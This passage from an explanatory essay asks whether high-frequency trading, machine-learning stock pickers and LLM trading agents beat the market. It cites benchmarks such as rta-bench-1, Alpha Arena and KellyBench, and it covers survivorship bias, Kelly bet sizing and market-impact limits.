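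That is roughly 50 cents a trade. These daily figures also leave out costs such as salaries, so a winning day was not necessarily profitable for the company. Fortune (2015) reported that critics of high-frequency trading took the record as a sign that fast traders have an unfair advantage. The arithmetic above shows that a tiny advantage would be enough to produce that record, but not whether the advantage was fair.

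### Races that last millionths of a second

Some of the profit in fast trading comes from latency arbitrage, the race to take offers that have just gone out of date. Everyone can see the news that made the offers outdated, so winning depends almost entirely on speed.

Economists had trouble measuring these races because an exchange's order book doesn't record failed attempts, such as when a program tries to buy and arrives too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include the exchange's notices of failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The economists counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the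 same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. A participant could be trying to take an outdated offer or, if the offer was its own, to cancel it.

The study found 537 races a day in the average share of the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Light travels only two or three kilometres in that time, which explains why firms pay to put their computers inside the exchange's building. About 22% of all trading in these shares happened in races.

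Winning the average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had turned into losses a second later. But there were so many races that the economists estimated the total at about £60 million a year in the UK. Assuming that other stock markets resemble London's, they estimated a worldwide total of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, an unusually busy year, the estimate was $7 billion. These sums cover only shares, not futures, currencies or government bonds.

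Six firms won 82% of the races. Of the outdated offers taken, these firms took about 80%, while other participants had posted 58%. On balance, money moved from slower traders to a handful of fast ones. Firms that post offers protect themselves by quoting wider spreads, which other investors pay. The economists put this cost at about 0.005% of the amount traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase, which a household wouldn't notice but a large pension fund might.

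Not all of the $5 billion is profit either, because the firms spend heavily on microwave links, special hardware and engineers to stay ahead. A language model that needs a second to answer is too slow to compete in this kind of trading, though it could help write the trading software.

### Machine learning on paper

Most of the public evidence about machine learning in stock selection comes from backtests, where nobody makes or loses money. The 2020 paper by Gu, Kelly and Xiu is the standard reference. Even its best neural network predicted the returns of individual shares only weakly, but a small advantage repeated over thousands of shares can be valuable, as it was for Virtu. Gu, Kelly and Xiu ranked shares each month by the network's forecasts, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. A summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova gives this strategy a Sharpe ratio of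 1.35 when larger companies get more of the money, against 0.61 for a simpler linear model. When every company gets the same amount, the network's ratio rises to 2.45.

The jump from 1.35 to 2.45 is suspicious because giving every company the same amount puts much more of the money into tiny companies, whose shares have wide spreads and thin order books. Even a correct forecast about such a share can be worthless to a fund whose own buying would move the price.

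Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2021) found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* that the programs' profits shrank considerably when the researchers excluded very small companies, companies in financial distress or turbulent periods in the market. Reasonable trading costs reduced the profits further, because the programs traded so often and took extreme positions. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov criticise the wider literature on stock-picking signals for largely ignoring trading costs and, in some cases, relying on data from as far back as the 1920s. Investors may since have learned about a signal and traded on it until it stopped being profitable.

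The critics still found some value in the forecasts. Avramov and his co-authors report that the deep learning signals made money in recent years and on shares bought outright, which matters because many investors cannot easily sell short. Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies* covers research in which the models also worked, although results depended on company size and the period tested. In that research, monthly forecasts gave about twice the alpha of yearly ones, but acting on them could cost much more. Other researchers deducted trading costs from strategies of this kind and still found an alpha of about 1.2% a month for one type of neural network. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the advantage remains, which depends heavily on which shares a fund trades and how cheaply it can trade them. A firm with very low costs could plausibly make money with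 these methods while a firm that copies them from a paper could not.

### Funds sold to the public as AI-run

Funds that advertise AI trade with real money and have to report results, which should make them a better test, but the label is unreliable. In 2024 the SEC penalised two US investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for making false claims about their use of AI. European regulators have found that very few funds say they use AI to choose investments, so there is little to compare.

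In a 2022 paper, Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren compared AI-powered mutual funds with similar funds run by people. The AI funds did not beat the market, but they did beat the human-run funds, partly because their trading costs were lower. The sample was small. Beating human-run funds is also a modest achievement, since the average one trails the market after fees. One of the best-known AI funds, an exchange-traded fund that opened in 2017 and used IBM's Watson to pick shares, had gained far less than the S&P 500 by the end of 2023.

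The most prominent case in 2026 is AIA Macro, a fund for professional investors run by Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms. It bases its decisions primarily on machine learning, although 80 people work on the fund. It gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. It has returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023 and manages more than $4.5 billion.

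| | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Macro | 11% | 16.4% |
| Pure Alpha, the firm's main human-led fund | 34% | 18.4% |
| S&P 500, without dividends | about 16% | 11.5% |

NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* gives the 2025 figures for the two funds. The AI fund beat the stock market in 2026 but not in 2025, and Bridgewater's people beat it in both periods, by a wide margin in 2025. The comparison makes the people look somewhat better than their longer record does, because Pure Alpha returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024.

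Over its whole life AIA Macro has trailed the S&P 500, which rose by about 18% a year from the end of 2023 to September 2026. Whether it has earned alpha depends on its beta, which Bridgewater has not published. A macro fund trades currencies, bonds and commodities as well as shares, so its beta could be close to zero. Its alpha would then be about 9% a year, assuming safe debt pays about 4%. With a beta of 0.5, its alpha would be about 2%. Either way, less than three years of results is too little to rule out luck. The record shows that a fund relying mainly on machine learning can trade billions of dollars and make a respectable return, but not that it can beat everyone else.

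Bridgewater's staff still design and supervise the system, so it does not test how a language model performs with sole control of a portfolio. Such tests have a much shorter record.

### Missing failures and hidden successes

Failed funds tend to disappear from the data, which causes an error that statisticians call survivorship bias. Suppose ten AI funds of equal size open together. Six gain 10%, and the other four lose 20% and close. A database that lists only open funds will show an average gain of 10%, although the investors as a group lost 2%. Such a database would omit the Twitter-mood fund and the genetic-programming fund, which both closed soon after opening.

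Luck can produce a good record in real trading, just as it can in a backtest. Of a thousand programs with no skill and an even chance of beating the market each year, about 31 will beat it five years running. Their owners will naturally advertise those results, and may sincerely believe that the programs work.

Medallion's record is too good for this explanation. Even a fund with a 70% chance of making money each year would have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of going 31 years without a loss, and Medallion's gains were also enormous. But it is still a survivor, and citing it as typical of what computers can earn leaves out the firms that tried to copy it and failed.

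Secrecy causes the opposite problem, because a firm with a profitable method has every reason to hide it. Outsiders know Medallion's returns mainly from Zuckerman's book and occasional leaks, and the numbers do not always agree. For 2016, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a gain of 25%, while Zuckerman gives 35.6%. The SEC examined Renaissance after Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed in 2008, and Simons later said that it found nothing wrong. That makes fraud unlikely, but it does not show how much of the profit came from better forecasts and how much from cheap trading or borrowing. Virtu disclosed its record only because it wanted to sell shares, and a firm with a worse record might not have sold any. Some private firms may have secretly done better than any of the examples here.

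### Who kept the gains

The Medallion fund earned about $100 billion in trading profits in its first three decades, mostly for its employees, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*. Simons, who owned much of the firm, was worth an estimated $31.8 billion when he died in 2024.

Virtu's profits went mainly to its founders and a few large backers. It had 151 employees at the end of 2013 and a net income of $182 million that year, or about $1.2 million per employee. The share sale it planned in 2014 would have given the public about 15% of the business and 2.4% of the votes.

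Clients have done well at some firms that rely heavily on computers. In 2025, D. E. Shaw's main fund gained 18.5% and AQR's equivalent gained 19.6%, both a little more than the S&P 500. But owners of a strategy that earns huge returns on a small amount of money don't need outside investors, so they keep it for themselves. The strategies they sell are usually those that work with billions of dollars but earn more ordinary returns.

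The losses on the other side of these trades fell partly on slower professional traders, as in the London races, and partly on investors who got slightly worse prices. But investors also gained from automation. Aquilina and his co-authors note that trading costs fell considerably as computers replaced people on trading floors, with most of the fall coming in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Someone who buys an index fund today benefits from those lower costs without owning a trading machine.

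## Can today's language models beat the market?

Unlike Medallion's programs, which learned from price records and only trade, a language model learns mostly from text, so any skill it has at picking shares comes from reading. In 2023 the economists Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang reported that ChatGPT had some skill. They gave it headlines about US companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. Buying shares after the headlines it rated good and selling short after those it rated bad would have gained more than 500% from October 2021 to December 2022, before trading costs. ChatGPT's training text all dated from before that period, so it could not have included the outcomes.

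Most later tests have been less favorable, and the 2023 result already had weaknesses. The strategy traded daily, so trading costs would have taken much of the gain, and the forecasts worked best for small companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade. ChatGPT also only had to judge headlines, which is easier than running a portfolio.

### From prompt to order

In an LLM trading agent, a program around the language model, often called a harness, collects the data, writes the prompt and sends the orders. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical agent from the benchmark rta-bench-1. The agent decides after every fifth market close. Its prompt starts with the state of the market, such as the trend of the S&P 500 and the volatility that traders expect. It then lists the agent's cash and holdings, and 56 large US companies, each with its recent returns,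 trading volume and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours.

The model replies with a list of orders in a fixed format, for example to buy one company's shares until they make up 8% of the account. The harness skips any order for a share that does not exist and fills the others at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. An empty list or a reply the harness cannot read leaves the portfolio unchanged.

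Alpha Arena, a public contest between models, works much the same way. In *Zero alpha*, Ross concedes that this looks a bit crazy to people who develop trading algorithms, but points out that the same approach has worked for a surprising number of other tasks.

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate harness, in which a manager agent consults others that read news, write code and criticise the plan, before a further agent places the trades. The added steps create more ways to fail. In one run with many tools available, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and then checked the account before it had updated. It treated the order as delayed and placed the same trade several more times, so the researchers discarded the run.

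### News and memories from the future

A backtest produces results in hours, but it is vulnerable to look-ahead bias, in which the tested strategy uses information that did not exist at the time of the trade. A language model can get such information from the news it is given or from what it memorized in training.

Backtests can easily mismatch news and prices. US exchanges normally close at 4 p.m., and many companies publish their results soon afterwards. Suppose a company reports excellent results at 4:05 and its shares open 6% higher the next morning. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date alone will pair the headline with the 4:00 closing price, so the program will appear to buy at a price that was no longer available when the news came out.

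Wang measured the effect on 2026 data with a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%), or $32 on a $10,000 position. With the true publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned 103 basis points each under date matching, but lost 8.3 once the timing was corrected.

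To test what GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had memorized, Wang asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, its answers were much worse and may have been no better than chance. A trading agent that uses this model and is tested on 2022 data could therefore be recalling price movements instead of forecasting them.

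Live tests avoid both problems. Yu, Li and You ran 21 models for 50 days in LiveTradeBench, a 2025 benchmark, and found that a model's ranking as a chatbot did not predict how well it traded. But newer models can't be tested live over the same 50 days, so each new generation needs a new contest.

### Ninety-one runs without a significant alpha

Wang designed rta-bench-1 as a backtest that keeps out later news and shows whether agents rely on memory of the period. The harness holds back each headline until the minute it was published. Each agent trades the same period both with real names and blind, with aliases for companies, numbers for dates and rescaled prices. To check for leaks, Wang replayed recorded runs on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day was random. If the agent's prompts up to that day changed, later data had leaked into them. When the agent made decisions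 on the chosen days, this check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted.

Six models played 91 runs over a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash followed by a rebound (2020). These are the average returns of the blind runs:

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
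| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Every model trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026 and beat it in 2022, both times because the models kept about half their money in cash. The trend-following rule, which buys shares that have been rising, beat every model in 2026 and 2020, but most models beat it in 2022. The 2020 returns are all inflated because the 56 companies are today's largest and have therefore done well since.

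Wang then split each run's return into the part due to the market, the part due to three investment styles (small companies, growth companies and recent winners), and the remainder, called alpha. In the median run, the market and styles accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant.

That test can detect only a large alpha in a single run. With about a year of returns, an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year to pass it, which would be exceptional for a human manager. The average alpha over all the runs is stronger evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Agents of this type therefore probably had no alpha on average, although some could have had a modest advantage.

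The individual trades also show little sign of skill. Half of the 9,101 purchases and sales in the runs beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where a run with no skill would rank at the 50th. The agents' timing was poor too. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low, and they had put only 42% back by the end of June, after most of the rebound.

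All five models that traded actively preferred companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's return. When Wang removed the headlines, or gave each company another company's headlines, the two models tested this way earned about as much as before. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the headlines predicted the next day's returns very slightly, which fits what Lopez-Lira and Tang found. But the top-rated shares changed so often that a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

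Agents that saw real names, and so could draw on memory, held more shares and therefore had higher betas, but they picked stocks no better. The agents were much better at following instructions than at picking stocks. When prompted to hold 30% cash in uncertain or dangerous markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points on average, and it held less in all six comparisons.

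A similar study of Chinese shares, by researchers at Tsinghua University, used larger models. Klement reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that five of the study's ten models beat the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, while the index gained 36.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of market and style, Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha of 0.2% over the whole period, and the other nine models, including Qwen, had negative alphas.

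### Alpha Arena

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season lasted from 18 October to 3 November 2025, according to AI World, and gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives the results:

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 |
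| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost 28% of their money, even though Bitcoin ended the contest close to where it started. Trading costs explain part of the loss. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades, and Nof1 found that in early runs fees had erased the agents' many small gains.

On 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. If the contest had ended that day, news reports would have called them brilliant traders.

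In a later round, eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Qwen, traded US technology shares. Each model received $10,000 for each of four competitions, which lasted two weeks and had different instructions. Business Standard reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their total capital. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the competition where the models knew how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

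Two weeks is far too short to rank the models. In Wang's backtests, two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The 32 results also come from the same few weeks of prices, so they are not independent evidence. But the market's direction is unlikely to explain such widespread losses, because Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. Frequent trading and high leverage are more likely causes.

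Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, told Business Standard that language models need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance of making money. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company's business is building a system for creating trading agents.

The blog Flat Circle counted 11 arenas of this kind. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every arena is weak evidence of skill, because some models are likely to profit by chance. If eight models each have an independent 30% chance of ending in profit, there is a 94% chance that at least one will.

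### Thousands of agents with users' money

DX Terminal Pro was a much larger test. In February and March 2026, users put their own cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, or vaults, each traded by an agent running the model Qwen3-235B. For 21 days the agents bought and sold 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.2% of the vaults made a profit and that the median vault ended with about half its starting value. Together, users withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, which suggests that the losses fell mainly on smaller vaults or that some large gains offset them.

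The test was harsh because each swap cost 2.3% and the organisers regularly eliminated the weakest token. Buying a token and selling it again at the same price lost about 4.6%. An agent that picked tokens at random would have lost money too. The vaults also provide less evidence than the same number of independent traders would, because they all used one model in one market. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

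The same laboratory then ran DXAP, in which several hundred agents, mostly running qwen3.7-plus, traded from June to August 2026. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset, never expire and allow high leverage. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. The agents lost a total of $217,000 over the first seven weeks. They would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees were not the main cause of the losses this time.

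Barton and colleagues compared the agents with people trading on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the people on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. The researchers drew the people from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. The agents also bet on rising prices more often (78% of trades against about 60%), so a weak market would have hurt them more. But the simulation left out some of the costs of real trading, so the agents would probably have done worse with real accounts.

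Many of the mistakes were elementary. The agents typically used leverage of five times in both calm and volatile markets. Almost half of the positions that were up at least 3% at some point within a day closed at a loss. Users' settings shaped much of this behaviour, since each step up on a risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4. The information the agents were shown also shaped their choices. They saw lists of the top three gainers, losers and most traded assets, and they chose the third-ranked gainer far more often than the fourth, which they were not shown.

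DX Terminal Pro and DXAP therefore tested harnesses and users' choices as much as models. The laboratory also replayed 416 recorded situations with several frontier models and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions, so a better model in the same harness might not have rescued the accounts.

### Betting on football

An agent with no skill can profit from a rising stock market, but football betting offers no similar help. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Before each day's matches, an agent saw the bookmakers' real odds and could write programs to analyse three decades of results. It had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny.

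A bettor needs better probabilities than the odds imply, and also needs to stake the right amount. The Kelly criterion, which gives the benchmark its name, sets the share of one's money to stake on a bet:

stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked. For an even-money bet (r = 1) with a 55% chance of winning, the stake is 10% of the bettor's money. If the true chance is only 50%, a bettor who keeps staking 10% will typically lose about 40% of his money over 100 bets. Slight overconfidence can therefore lead to large losses.

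Each model played the season five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% accounts for some of the losses, but the models' probabilities were also less accurate than those implied by the odds. Bad execution added to the losses. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function for sizing bets but never used it, and that run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on one match. In one run GPT-5.4 recognised that it had no advantage and switched to penny bets, probably the best decision any of the models made.

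The season ended before these models were trained, so remembering the results should have helped them. GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but then followed its statistical model because the instructions banned betting on intuition.

Grady and colleagues also had specialists from betting funds draw up a marking scheme for the strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5% of the available points. Giving it more than 30 research papers did not improve its results, but giving it the marking scheme did, in a trial of three runs. This suggests the models could do better with the same data if they knew which methods mattered. The five runs all used the same season's results, so the benchmark is better for identifying bad habits than for measuring exact returns.

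### Tests in which models made money

Some live tests have had better results. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues had ten models trade in the foreign exchange market under identical conditions. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns, GLM and GPT had roughly broken even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had lost substantial amounts. A general rise in prices cannot explain the gains, because one currency rises only when another falls, but luck can. Ten traders with no skill would also end up as winners and losers after six weeks, and the ranking differs greatly from those in other tests. Kimi, for example, did worst in the Chinese share study and in KellyBench, though the versions differed.

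In LiveMACE, Zhao and colleagues had five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20) trade US shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Returns across the 23 valid runs ranged from −2.1% to +7.8%, and 21 runs ended in profit. The market probably produced much of the gain, since buying and holding the same assets was also profitable.

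The differences between models are just as hard to attribute to skill. Qwen3-Max earned 6.8% in the simplest harness but 0.3% when it also had memory, while DeepSeek went from a small loss to a 7.1% gain when it had more tools. Among the models with extra tools, Grok had the highest return but the lowest score for how well it used them.

The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) reports that Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, had similar success with a Claude agent. Trading pretend money, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained 4.5%. Nesler had repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades because it kept choosing large, safe companies. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 would have gained nearly 7% from the market's rise alone, so skill isn't needed to explain the result. His result is more believable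 than one viral post's claim of a 5,860% gain in two days.

Models may do better at narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models, tests how well ten of them predict company earnings. It gives them filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, Business Standard reports. How good that is depends on how many estimates went up. If 60% did, always guessing "up" would have been right 60% of the time. The share price may also already reflect the same forecast. Still, an investment firm could combine such predictions with its own data, which seems more promising than letting a model manage the whole account.

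### Would stronger models do better?

None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of late 2026. Many of the models tested were small or already out of date by then, so their losses don't show how the newest models would perform.

There are reasons to expect improvement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided ruin in every KellyBench run, unlike the weaker models. Many of the worst losses came from mistakes that a more careful model could avoid, such as trading too often or failing to use its own code. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, finds that models tend to get better at predicting earnings with each release. A stronger model could also run in a better harness that gives it time to search for data and test its own strategies. Nof1 plans to allow some of this in Alpha Arena's next season.

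An agent that avoided mistakes would earn the market's return, minus costs. Beating the market requires information or analysis that other traders lack, but Wang's agents read public headlines hours after everyone else. For large US companies, Wang found no measurable profit left an hour after a headline appeared. A more intelligent agent reading the same headlines equally late would have to trade at the same prices. It might do better with small companies, or with research that takes days instead of minutes, but these tests provide little evidence about either.

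A live test would also take years. If its returns were as noisy as those of Wang's agents, a model with a true alpha of 5% a year would need about eight years to pass the usual statistical test, and by then it would be long obsolete. The public may not see the best results either. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage, and that people who do build a bot with one will soon learn to keep quiet about it.

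## How much could a far more capable system earn by honest trading?

Tests of today's models are weak evidence of what a much stronger one would earn. But that system would have to trade in existing markets, and researchers have measured some of the limits on profit there. Honest trading here means making money by forecasting better and acting faster, not by stealing or misleading other traders.

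### Many small bets

The case for enormous gains starts with how much such a system could read. A human analyst can follow perhaps a few dozen companies closely. A system running as thousands of copies could read every filing, court document and local newspaper article about every listed company in the world, and form a new opinion on each share every day. Even if each opinion were only slightly better than a guess, the small gains from so many could add up to a large profit.

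Richard Grinold, a researcher at an investment firm, put this into a formula in 1989:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year)

The information ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of the part of the return that the market does not explain. For a portfolio with no exposure to the market, it equals the Sharpe ratio. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect foresight. For simple up-or-down bets of equal size, skill is twice the hit rate, minus one.

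| Hit rate | Skill per bet | Independent bets a year for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.75% | 0.015 | about 17,800 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 100 |

The top row uses the hit rate that Robert Mercer reportedly gave for Medallion.

Correlation between bets limits how much a trader gains by making more of them. If every pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.01, then any number of bets is equivalent to at most 100 independent ones, and a trader with a 55% hit rate can't get a ratio above 1. A system with forecasts for 50,000 shares might be making the equivalent of only a few hundred independent bets, because many of the forecasts depend on the same interest rates or oil price. Hedging removes some of this overlap but rarely all of it.

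### The Kelly rule and a 7.4-fold year

The Kelly rule for sizing bets, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956 and which KellyBench applied to football, also has a version for investments. Let m be a strategy's average yearly return above the risk-free rate, s its volatility, and L the leverage, meaning dollars of positions for each dollar of the trader's own money. Then, approximately:

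growth = L × m − L² × s² / 2

Growth here is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, minus the growth from a safe deposit. The second term is the growth lost to volatility. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% turns a dollar into 75 cents, although the average return is zero. Growth is highest when L = m / s², where it equals half the square of the Sharpe ratio.

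A strategy that earns 20% a year above the risk-free rate with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 2. The Kelly rule sets its leverage at 20, which gives a continuously compounded growth rate of 4 − 2 = 2 per year. Since e² is about 7.4, the trader's money typically grows 7.4-fold in a year before costs. At that rate, $1 million becomes $1.2 trillion in seven years.

The calculation assumes that returns arrive in small, independent steps and that the trader adjusts positions continuously at no cost. It also assumes that the trader knows the Sharpe ratio exactly, that the ratio stays at 2 however large the fund becomes, and that the trader can borrow $19 for each $1 of its own at the risk-free rate. Ordinary US brokerage customers can generally borrow only half the price of the shares they buy. At that limit, a leverage of 2, the same strategy grows by about 46% a year, which is an excellent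 return but too slow for the trader to take over anything soon.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the trader's wealth has a volatility of 200% a year and an even chance of falling to half the starting amount at some point. Betting half as much keeps three quarters of the growth rate, while betting twice as much reduces growth to zero. Growth is also zero for a system that overestimates its skill by a factor of two, for example by believing its Sharpe ratio is 2 when it is really 1.

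### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

Suppose a system could forecast the news. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment close to this. The investment adviser gave 118 young adults with financial training $50 each and showed them Wall Street Journal front pages from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with any information about price moves blacked out. For each page, the players could bet on the S&P 500 and on 30-year US government bonds at prices from before the news came out, with leverage of up to 50 times in each market.

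The players guessed the direction correctly on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They gained 3.2% on average, but about half lost money and 16% went bust. They did not bet more on days when they were more often right, and they used more than 20 times leverage on about 30% of trading days. Elm Wealth calculated that someone who expected to be right 55% of the time should have used about 6 times leverage for shares and 8 times for bonds. With the same guesses and those bet sizes, the average gain would have been 10% and nobody would have gone bust.

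Five experienced professional traders did much better, finishing the 15 days with an average of 2.3 times their starting money. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Even with tomorrow's front page, they were right on only about 63% of their trades. Prices depend on what investors already expected, and a front page does not show that. Good employment figures can push shares down if investors had expected better ones, or if the figures lead them to expect higher interest rates.

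In June 2026 the firm published results for four AI models, in Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). Each model played ten rounds with $1 million of pretend money, under instructions to act like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor:

| Model | Average final wealth | Correct direction | Average daily return | Daily volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
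| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.59 million | 60.7% | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | $1.47 million | 54.3% | 3.9% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | $0.97 million | 48.8% | 4.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.49 million | 42.3% | 1.0% | 38.5% |

Grok and Gemini both had positive average daily returns but lost money because they bet too much. The clearest example is a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 55.3% of the time and gained an average of 8.3% a day, but had daily volatility of 53.3%. The growth formula gives 0.083 − 0.533²/2 ≈ −0.06, a loss of about 6% a day, and the model did lose almost half its money. Its daily Sharpe ratio was 0.16, so even the aggressive Kelly rule would have set daily volatility at 16%, less than a third of its actual volatility.

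All four models explained the Kelly rule very well when Elm Wealth asked them about betting on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to shares. When the researchers told the stronger versions to consult the firm's book on bet sizing, Gemini's volatility fell to 9.9% and it finished with $1.30 million, although its guesses were hardly better than before. Claude Opus 4.7 also became more cautious, perhaps too cautious, and its final wealth fell from $3.34 million to $1.37 million.

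The results are better evidence about bet sizing than about forecasting. All the days came before the models' training ended, so memory may have helped, even though the researchers told the models to reason only from the news and monitored most models' reasoning. The ten rounds also reused the same 15 days, so there were only about 30 separate bets, and a 60.7% hit rate on that many could easily be luck.

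A more capable system could presumably avoid sizing its positions badly, but surprises are harder to avoid. Nobody can read about an earthquake before it happens or a minister's decision before it is made, and leverage makes such events dangerous even for a trader who is usually right. At 20 times leverage, a sudden 5% loss on the positions wipes out all of the trader's capital. The US stock market has moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000 and by more than 9% on seven, according to Elm Wealth. A hedged portfolio usually moves less, but its hedges can fail on those days.

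### The square-root law of market impact

Skill at sizing does not help with the cost of trading in large amounts. Researchers have found that market impact follows a surprisingly regular pattern, the square-root law:

price movement ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Y is a constant close to 1. The order here means everything the trader buys or sells to carry out one decision, usually in many small pieces. In *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues found roughly this pattern in nearly 500,000 futures trades by their own firm, the hedge fund manager Capital Fund Management. They point out that the effect is strong even for small orders, since buying a hundredth of a day's volume moves the price by a tenth of its daily volatility.

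Suppose that $1 billion of a company's shares change hands each day, that daily volatility is 2% and that Y is 1:

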